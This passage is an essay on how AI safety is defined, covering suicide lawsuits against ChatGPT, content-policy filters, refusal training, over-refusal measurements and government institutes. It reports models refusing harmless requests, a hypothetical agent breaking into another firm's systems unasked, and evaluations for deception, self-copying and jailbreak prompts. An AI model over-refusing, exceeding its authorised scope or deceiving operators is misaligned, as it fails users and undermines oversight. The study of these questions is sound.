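If the lawyers are right about the design, a content filter may not be enough. One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. Both words are common in introductions to ancient philosophy, so a filter that checked each reply separately would have no reason to block them. The family also alleges plainer failures, including that ChatGPT didn't end the conversation when Mathias expressed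 suicidal thoughts.

These cases are a problem for anyone who treats harms from speech as a matter of manners and so leaves them out of AI safety. They are also a problem for anyone who limits AI safety to systems that do something their designers didn't want, since the Raines allege that ChatGPT worked as designed. They don't show that the broad conception is better than the engineering one, because engineers already count a death as harm, whatever caused it. Those two conceptions differ on the hiring model.

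### The test cases

On the broad conception, work to prevent any of the seven harms can be AI safety. The car crash, the pathogen, the agent's break-in and the suicidal teenager are clear cases, because each involves actual or possible serious harm to someone from an AI system.

The hiring model belongs to AI safety because its unfair treatment harms the women whose applications it marks down. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention a debate about whether anyone can measure fairness, which affects whether all research on fair algorithms counts as harm reduction. If the company fixed the bias but gave rejected applicants no explanation, a campaign for explanations might fall outside the field. The case of the worker who loses a job to a machine could belong to the field because Weidinger and colleagues' list includes economic harms.

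Whether protecting a model's weights from theft counts as AI safety depends on the purpose of the work, because the definition is about what research aims at. It counts if the purpose is to keep terrorists from using the weights, but not if the purpose is to protect a trade secret, even when the work is exactly the same.

The same is true of the racial slur. A filter that protects people from abuse is a safety measure on this view, though a minor one, and it deserves only as much money and attention as the harm it prevents justifies. If a company installs the filter only to keep its advertisers happy, it is doing content moderation but not AI safety.

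## AI safety as limits on what a model may say

In chatbot products, "safety" often means following the company's content policy, which is a more practical meaning than any of the definitions above. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), which compares two ways of training OpenAI's models, counts a reply as safe if an automated grader found no violation of OpenAI's content policy. A safety engineer would instead ask how likely the reply was to hurt someone.

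This working meaning of AI safety is useful to companies whose products answer millions of messages a day, though few people defend it as a definition. Company staff write a policy, divide it into hazard categories and collect labelled examples. They train the model to decline or limit certain answers, and filter what users type and what the model writes. Human reviewers look at some conversations, and the company restricts or closes some accounts.

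### Policies and lists of hazards

The large AI companies publish general statements of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They also have more detailed rules for particular subjects. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI changed its rules on crime. Under the old rules, the model refused anyone who seemed to want "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. Under the new ones, the test is whether the reply would provide "meaningful facilitation", that is, make a harmful act materially easier. The model can now give an overview of well-known methods to someone who asks how car thieves work. But it should politely refuse someone who says they want to blow up a building, even if they ask only for general information that the policy otherwise allows.

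Companies don't agree on a list of hazards. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presents a filter that Meta released for anyone to use, and describes its six categories as a sample because the industry had no standard list. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot test with twelve categories. MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics, developed the test. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) names only a few kinds of request that the company particularly wants its chatbot to refuse.

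| Hazard | Llama Guard | AILuminate | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful language | Shares a category with violence | Own category | Not named |
| Biological weapons | Under guns and illegal weapons | Under indiscriminate weapons | Named |
| Hacking | Not named | Under nonviolent crimes | Named, as cyber weapons |
| Suicide and self-harm | Own category | Own category | Named |
| Sexual content | Own category | Optional category, with a separate one for child sexual exploitation | Only child sexual abuse material |
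| Defamation and privacy | Not named | Own categories | Not named |
| Medical, legal, financial and election advice | Not named | Optional category | Not named |

A company may still restrict some content in a category missing from its list. Llama Guard has a general category for criminal planning, which would probably cover some hacking, and xAI describes the few hazards it names as priorities. AILuminate makes two categories optional because an app for children and an app for adults need different rules about sex.

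A list of categories doesn't settle most of the difficult decisions, so annotators need further rules. AILuminate's annotators judge the chatbot's reply and use the question only as context. They allow generic information that anyone could find with a search engine, but not obscure knowledge that helps with a crime or ordinary facts assembled into a plan. A bank robber in a story may urge his accomplice to go through with the robbery, but the chatbot may not urge the user to commit one.

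The rule for medical and legal advice shows how much this kind of safety differs from reliability. Annotators check whether the advice comes with a disclaimer, not whether it is true. A reply that gives the wrong dose of a medicine passes if it suggests consulting a doctor, and one that gives the right dose fails if it has no warning. Even a reply that gives the correct time and place to vote needs a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their list sorts hazardous content and "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

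### Training and filters

To train the filter Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues started with questions that people had asked an Anthropic chatbot in research on harmful replies. One of Meta's models answered them, sometimes helpfully and sometimes with a refusal, and specialists at Meta labelled the question and answer in each of the 13,997 resulting pairs. About half of the questions were harmless, 3,915 were about planning crimes, and only 89 were about suicide or self-harm, so the filter had far fewer examples of suicide and self-harm to learn from than of criminal planning.

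Refusal training also uses labelled or graded examples. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes two stages. The model first learns to imitate examples of reasoning about the refusal policy before answering. Reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, then adjusts which requests the model refuses. This second stage includes harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

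Llama Guard is itself a language model. It receives the list of categories, the conversation, and an instruction to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, the categories involved. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Only the answer is unsafe, so a filter that checked just the user's messages would miss it.

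Developers can remove categories from the list. To train Llama Guard to follow such changes, Inan and colleagues took some unsafe examples, deleted the violated categories from the instructions, and relabeled the examples "safe" without changing their text. Whether a slur counts as unsafe therefore depends on whether the policy mentions hate, although the slur hurts the reader equally either way.

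Older filters, such as the one trained on Kenyan workers' labels, learn from examples and are not given the written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers have to retrain such a filter whenever the policy changes. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025, instead take the policy as input each time they run and reason about whether the text violates it. Llama Guard could already adapt to a new list of categories to some extent, but OpenAI trained its models specifically to reason from policies that developers write themselves.

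OpenAI found that this method can be less accurate than a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that reasoning about every message is slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, the company used as much as 16 per cent of its total computing power for safety reasoning.

OpenAI worked on the release with Discord, a chat platform, and ROOST, which Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes as a $27 million non-profit that builds safety tools for platforms without access to expensive moderation software. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use the models to find posts about cheating, and a review site could use them to find fake reviews. The software can enforce almost any rule about text, so it can be used for ordinary moderation tasks like these, even though few people would call cheating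 at a video game an AI safety problem.

People remain involved throughout. OpenAI trained the internal version of its policy-reading filter by rewarding it for matching human experts' decisions, and AILuminate's annotators pass borderline replies on for another review. A company can also treat particular users differently. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model to refuse requests more readily from users flagged as potentially high risk. Users who are probably under 18 get stricter rules about subjects such as eating disorders and romantic roleplay. As a last resort, a company can close an account, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the attack.

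### When to block a message

A filter usually produces a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the company blocks the message. Suppose the score is an accurate estimate of the probability *p* that the message is harmful. Let C_false be the loss from wrongly blocking a harmless message and C_miss the loss from wrongly allowing a harmful one. Assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

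Blocking is a mistake only if the message is harmless, so its average cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Allowing the message is a mistake only if it is harmful, so its average cost is *p* × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If letting a harmful message through is as bad as blocking an innocent one, the company should block messages that are more likely harmful than not. If letting an insult through is twice as bad as blocking an innocent remark, the company should block any message with more than a one in three chance of being an insult. If helping someone make a pathogen is 9,999 times as bad as turning away a biology student, the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and the company should block many questions that are almost certainly innocent.

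These wrong blocks add up because most messages are harmless. Suppose that out of a million messages, 1,000 break the policy and 999,000 are harmless. A strict filter catches 95 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless messages. A lenient filter catches 80 per cent and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent.

| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 950 | 800 |
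| Violations missed | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 9% | 44% |

If harmful messages are rare, a filter that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless messages can still produce flags that are wrong more than nine times in ten. Closing an account because of one such flag would be unfair.

The strict filter catches 150 more violations but also flags 8,991 more harmless messages, or about 60 for each extra violation. It is worth using only if missing a violation is at least 60 times as bad as blocking a harmless message. That is easily true for pathogens but seems false for insults, since hardly anyone would block 60 harmless messages to stop one rude remark.

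The threshold rule leads to the same answer if we treat the two filters as one filter with two settings. Of the 9,141 messages that only the strict setting flags, 150 (1.6 per cent) are violations. If a miss is 60 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/61, which is also 1.6 per cent.

Anthropic made a choice of this kind with its defences against hacking. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026, it said its filters would keep blocking some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution" while it worked to make the filters more accurate.

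A company can also use more than one filter. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs a small, fast filter that misses little, then uses the slower policy-reading model to review the messages that filter flags. In the example above, the slower model would have to review only the 10,940 messages flagged by the strict filter, about 1 per cent of the total.

The harms are harder to estimate than the probabilities, and they fall on different people. A screenshot of a chatbot's racist joke embarrasses the company, while a wrongly refused question mostly inconveniences the user, so a company that counts only its own losses may block too much. But it may block too little if most of the harm would fall on strangers, as in a pandemic.

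When a user is suicidal, a chatbot can do serious harm either by answering or by refusing. Explaining a method may contribute to the person's death, but ending the conversation may leave them alone. If the chatbot can only answer or refuse, adjusting how readily it refuses can't remove both risks.

### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI adopted a third option with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan and colleagues call it a "safe completion". The model gives as much help as the policy allows, which may be a general explanation without the dangerous details.

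"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions" criticizes refusal training mainly for teaching models to guess what the user intended. In its example, OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. It fully answered the one worded like an engineering problem but refused the one that began by asking how to light the material. GPT-5 withheld the figures even for the engineering version, but it recommended professional standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft questions for suppliers.

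During training, one grader scores each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance with the policy, and another scores its helpfulness on the same scale. The reward is the product of the two scores. In a made-up example, complete instructions for a bomb might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for compliance, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for compliance, for a reward of 0.1. A safe general explanation might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for compliance, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. Suggesting a better alternative also counts as helpful.

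Partial answers lower the threshold at which a company should stop answering in full. Suppose answering a harmful request in full does 9 units of damage and refusing a harmless one does 1. The company should then refuse when the probability of harm exceeds 10 per cent. If a partial answer to a harmless request does only 0.25 units of damage, it becomes better than a full answer at 0.25/9.25, or about 3 per cent. The company can be more careful because wrongly restricting an answer does less damage, provided the partial answer leaves out what a malicious user needs.

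Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 difficult prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 broke the policy less often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. But GPT-5 was also newer and more capable in other ways, so the researchers trained two smaller models that differed only in the safety method. Reviewers compared these models' replies about illegal behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87 per cent for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30 per cent; the rest were ties.

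So the controlled test is evidence of a large gain in helpfulness and little change in safety. The remaining mistakes were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe replies could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. OpenAI did all of this testing itself, and a model did most of the grading.

xAI also uses similar training for some subjects in Grok 4.20. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the refusal but is meant to make it more constructive.

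### What three companies call safety

AI companies publish a system card or model card with a new model to report how they tested it. These documents show whether the companies equate safety with limits on what a model may say.

OpenAI uses "safety" both broadly and narrowly in the Astra card. The card opens with a "Safety Overview" whose first point is the model's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. The overview also covers whether the model stays within its authorised scope. A later section called "Model Safety" is mainly about disallowed content, including the special rules for teenagers. Sections on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training), health, factual errors and alignment come next, followed by the detailed assessment of catastrophic capabilities. OpenAI moved that assessment to section 2 in the card for the next version, according to *GPT-6.2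 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi, who goes through these cards section by section.

The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 starts with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, and then covers tests of hacking ability. Disallowed content comes third, under "Safeguards and harmlessness". This part includes child safety, mental health, bias and political even-handedness. A separate heading, "Agentic safety", covers how the model behaves when it acts on a computer and people try to misuse or trick it.

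Anthropic's model cards used to put tests of what a model says nearer the front. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 10.5 pages of "safety evaluations" in the 122-page card for Claude 4, starting on page 11, and 36 pages on extreme risks, starting on page 87. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview puts the test results for conversations about suicide in an appendix, on page 223, according to *Section 8*, a summary of that appendix.

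Google distinguishes "content safety" from "frontier safety". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports on disallowed content under "Ethics and Content Safety". Google publishes its full tests for catastrophic risk in separate reports under its Frontier Safety Framework, and Google DeepMind says the model cards summarise them. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* notes that readers had to combine three documents to get the company's whole safety claim for Gemini 3 Pro.

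The order of sections is weak evidence of what a company cares about, since it may depend on regulations or on what is new in a model. But none of the three companies uses "safety" only for limits on speech. Outside testers also treat content as one subject among several. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes a tracker from the security company Gray Swan that has 17 criteria covering content safety, cybersecurity, data protection and other areas.

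### How often models refuse harmless requests

Testers usually measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and counting how many it refuses.

Recent models rarely refuse harmless text prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 5,914 harmless prompts taken from existing tests. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. The models had almost no room left to improve on the older tests. Jordan also repeated refused prompts four times. Each model refused between 9 and 144 prompts on some tries but not others, so a user who gets a refusal may only need to ask again.

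Anthropic's own figures are similarly low. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a review of one of its cards, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 0.05 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. The refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Opus 4.5 also responded harmlessly to 99.78 per cent of requests that violated the rules. Its successors also seem to refuse harmless requests rarely, though Anthropic's summaries for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 describe this without giving rates.

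The balance is harder to strike in programming. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

Models refuse harmless requests even more often when the requests are spoken. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests audio models on spoken requests that only seem harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8 per cent of them and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4 per cent. Much of the problem was that the models made poor use of background information, such as video game sounds that might make it clear that a question about killing someone is about the game. Every model refused less often when given a written description of the background.

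These rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts, so they don't measure how often models refuse ordinary users, and figures from different companies' private tests aren't comparable. Google reports only changes from its previous model and says "unjustified refusals" remain low. OpenAI says Astra refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer judgmental warnings than its predecessors.

A simple count of refusals also treats them all alike. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates replies from 1, for a direct answer, to 5, for scolding the user or ending the conversation. A reply that declines one detail but offers a useful alternative gets a 2.

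The published rates may also leave out messages that filters block. OpenAI runs its content evaluations on the model without the additional safeguards in its products, and Jordan recorded blocks by the companies' filters separately from refusals. A model could therefore score very well on over-refusal even if its filter blocks many harmless messages. Anthropic says its filters against hacking sometimes block harmless messages.

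### The case from trust and safety

People in trust and safety have a good reason to call their work safety, because the harms they try to prevent already happen and many are serious. Someone can use an AI system to write threats, plan a fraud or make sexual images of a child. Companies can see that they should prevent this without a theory of superintelligence.

Researchers who limit what models may say can also measure their success in a way that researchers who try to prevent human extinction can't. The AILuminate benchmark, for example, has 24,000 prompts, half of them confidential so that developers can't train their models to pass. Each half has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Some imitate users who ask directly, and others imitate users who offer an excuse, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. A group of models judges the replies, people check a small sample, and each chatbot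 gets a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent".

Eight of AILuminate's twelve categories of harm concern crimes or other legal wrongs, such as violence, child sexual exploitation, defamation and breaches of privacy. Here a moderator can often point to a law, which partly answers the objection that the company is imposing its own taste. But the law usually prohibits burglary, not explaining how burglars work, so the company still has to decide how much explanation to allow.

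These tests measure policy violations rather than harm, which weakens the claim about measurement. A reply can follow every rule and still be useless to someone in despair. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi objects that OpenAI's mental health tests check whether the model broke the rules, when the important question is whether its reply helped or harmed the user.

AILuminate also tests only single questions and answers, so it can't detect a danger that develops over weeks, as the Raine family alleges happened to their son. Companies have started to test longer conversations. OpenAI uses simulated users who respond to what the model says, and in some of its tests no single message reveals the danger. Anthropic's Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94 per cent of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 64 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. *Section 8* attributes the improvement to updated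 graders, so it is unclear how much the model itself changed.

The argument from present, measurable and illegal harm shows that moderating a chatbot can be safety work, but not that AI safety should mean only this. Car crashes are also present and measurable, and a careless driver who causes one may have broken the law, so these features don't single out chatbot moderation.

### The test cases

The racial slur is the clearest case on this view, provided the company's policy forbids it. Llama Guard and AILuminate both have a category for hate, but xAI's list of priorities doesn't include it. The same sentence could therefore count as unsafe from one company's chatbot but not from another's.

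The examples of the suicidal teenager and the pathogen also fall under this view, since every list in the table covers self-harm and biological weapons. Under this view, unlike the other three, the slur and the pathogen are plainly the same kind of problem, because both involve replies that the policy rules out.

The agent's break-in is a borderline case. OpenAI now applies its content policies to actions as well as words. For example, it tests whether an agent will help a user commit fraud. But nobody asked the agent to break into another firm's systems, and OpenAI covers that sort of behaviour under alignment.

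The hiring model mostly falls outside this sense of AI safety because its output is a score, which contains no offensive words for a filter to find. This may change, since MLCommons has explored bias as an additional hazard for AILuminate, and Anthropic tests its chatbots for bias alongside disallowed content.

The car crash and the theft of a model's weights have nothing to do with what a model may say.

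## What governments include in AI safety

Governments seldom define AI safety, so it is more useful to look at what they ask their AI institutes to test and which harms they leave to other laws. When a government changes which harms it includes, it may move staff, money and legal duties from one harm to another. Since 2023, Britain and the United States have stopped treating most speech as part of AI safety. China's rules treat forbidden speech as a security risk, and the European Union deals with speech mainly in separate laws.

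### Britain

In November 2023 the British government held the first global AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), acknowledged that AI safety had no agreed definition and suggested "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms could be deliberate or accidental, and physical, psychological or economic. Harding and Kirk-Giannini later defended a very similar definition.

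The government nonetheless limited the summit mostly to misuse and loss of control. It said it didn't want to duplicate the work that bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe were already doing on misinformation, bias and automation. Some critics suspected that the focus on "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones, suited the companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation.

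The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the summit, was broader and put societal harms alongside misuse and loss of control. Its examples include a chatbot that suggests a toxic substance as medicine, one that flatters a user's radical views until he commits a crime, and models that repeat derogatory stereotypes from their training data. According to the UK government's record of the chair's statement, participants found misuse and loss of control "particularly pressing" but also discussed the wider effects on society.

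The government launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it proposed to evaluate four things:

- how much a model could help malicious people, for example with cybercrime, chemistry, biology or disinformation
- effects on society, including psychological harm, manipulation, loss of privacy, biased outputs and damage to democracy
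- how well a model's safeguards, and the protection of its weights, withstand attack
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or copying itself

The UK government promised to explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, in a statement quoted in PublicTechnology's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave tools for checking training data for bias as an example of what the institute might build.

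On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the new government's technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team working alongside the interior ministry.

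Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That claim doesn't fit the founding text, which lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate. He may still have been right about how the staff spent their time, since a founding document records only what an organisation intends to do.

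Kyle also said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms it had promised to tackle through the AI Safety Institute. The Fairness Innovation Challenge usefully supports new remedies for bias, but it doesn't replace the original proposal to test the most advanced models for bias before and after their release.

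In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute saw the renamed UK institute's planned work with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards using advanced AI in the military. It argued that such systems have weaknesses that can themselves endanger national security.

The institute kept more of its earlier scope than its new name suggested. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, so loss of control was still included. The institute also still covered some content, namely sexual images of children. Its researchers continued to study persuasion, which the founding text had listed. In December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, for which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to chatbots about politics.

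The government mainly dropped bias and lawful speech, areas where people disagree about what is harmful. Kyle told Parliament that the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute* describes its mission as understanding "the risks posed by advanced AI", which would also fit the institute's old name.

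### The United States

President Biden's administration set up a US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

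Lutnick gave no example of censorship by the institute. He asked the renamed centre to make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with foreign ones and represent the country in opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation. Carvao (2025) found the language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick promised to keep AI secure to national security standards but also said such standards would no longer limit innovators.

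The new centre still examines some speech. Lutnick's list of its tasks includes looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. When the centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it reported that they repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party claims as the American models did. Measuring what a chatbot says makes political speech a matter of security, though it isn't censorship. The administration's order "Preventing Woke AI" also set conditions on the opinions expressed by chatbots that federal agencies buy.

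The terminology changed again on 29 September 2026, when an order replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, officials must say "Super Intelligence" where the law allows and propose a definition within 60 days. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so its full name no longer contains either "AI" or "safety".

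The centre's work is still recognisable as AI safety. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a test it had developed with the centre, made up of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be put to good or bad use. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the roughly 30 models that Scale tested were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67 per cent. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dangerous, it usually answered. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

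In November the centre asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much a model adds to what a person could already do. It measures danger more directly than a count of policy violations does.

The public has seen little of the results. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. The November draft is about methods, so it doesn't replace those reports. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

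Two former officials also told the news agency that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that a White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason for a similar plan. Being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. He thought this overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

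### The White House accord

On the day he changed the terminology, Trump signed an agreement with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but didn't sign.

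The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, which commits each company to monitoring the "capabilities and alignment" of its models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and ensuring that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that these controls work, an outside auditor will assess them independently, and a board committee will oversee everyone involved.

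The companies also agreed to meet to "improve the safety of their systems". Here "safety" means preventing misuse and autonomy risk, and the four commitments don't mention bias, children or offensive speech. The phrase "areas like" allows for other subjects, but a company could keep every commitment without testing any conversations about suicide.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Business Standard points out that, until then, there is no common auditor or testing method, so a company can choose who checks its models and how. The Associated Press adds that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether companies keep their promises.

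### China

Chinese has one ordinary word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. It appears in the expressions for road safety, food safety, cybersecurity and national security. Translators must choose between the two English words, so a Chinese document may appear in English as a text on "AI safety" or "AI security". The British institute's old and new names would be the same in a literal Chinese translation.

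China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the Chinese public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate material that incites people to overthrow the state, damages the country's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. The article that sets out these requirements also requires providers to prevent discrimination.

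A national standard that took effect in November 2025, GB/T 45654, turns these duties into tests. Its appendix lists 31 *anquan* risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, promoting violence |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or health |
| Commercial wrongs | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets |
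| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, loss of privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of particular services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers |

A joke about the Communist Party and a mistake about a patient's medicine can both be *anquan* risks. But the rules on political content apply to every service, while reliability comes last and applies only to services with special needs, such as medical advice.

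Providers must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Testers sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. A second set contains questions the chatbot should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of those sampled. A third set contains questions it should answer, on subjects including Chinese history, culture and the political system, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of them.

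The third set tests for over-refusal. To pass, a company has to train its model to talk about politics within the limits the government sets, because a chatbot that changes the subject whenever someone mentions China would fail.

The Chinese government says its rules are meant to help generative AI develop in a healthy way and to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, argued in its 2023 report on internet freedom that governments such as China's were trying to make chatbots comply with their censorship systems.

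This criticism seems right about the political rules. A chatbot does not protect the person asking when it refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Defenders of the rules could justify many of the bans on China's list, such as the one on incitement to terrorism, by replying that every country forbids some speech and that other countries have these bans too. That argument does not justify the bans that protect the government from criticism.

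The Chinese government also counts catastrophic risks as part of AI safety. A 2024 version of the requirements called for providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy or modify themselves, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a nonbinding document published in September 2025, covers loss of control over AI. So Chinese officials worry about many of the same dangers as the AI Security Institute in London, but they use one word for both these dangers and forbidden political opinions.

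### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are so capable that they create "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, tells these companies how they can comply. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that they must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
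- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Only the last of these is mainly about what a model says to people. The code defines it as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions. A racial slur falls well outside this definition, as does a conversation with one suicidal teenager, however terrible the result.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks, but the final code doesn't. One legal argument for leaving it out is that the AI Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most capable models, and quite simple models can discriminate. Critics still thought the drafters had given up too much. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the drafting process in March 2025 because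 the code didn't protect people's access to reliable information.

The EU covers most harms from speech in other laws. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections, children and mental health, as well as the spread of illegal content. The act is easiest to apply to a chatbot when it is built into a platform. In January 2026, for example, the European Commission opened an investigation into X under this law after the platform's chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people.

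Other parts of the AI Act deal with speech. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a machine, and the Act prohibits AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as their age. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material starting in December.

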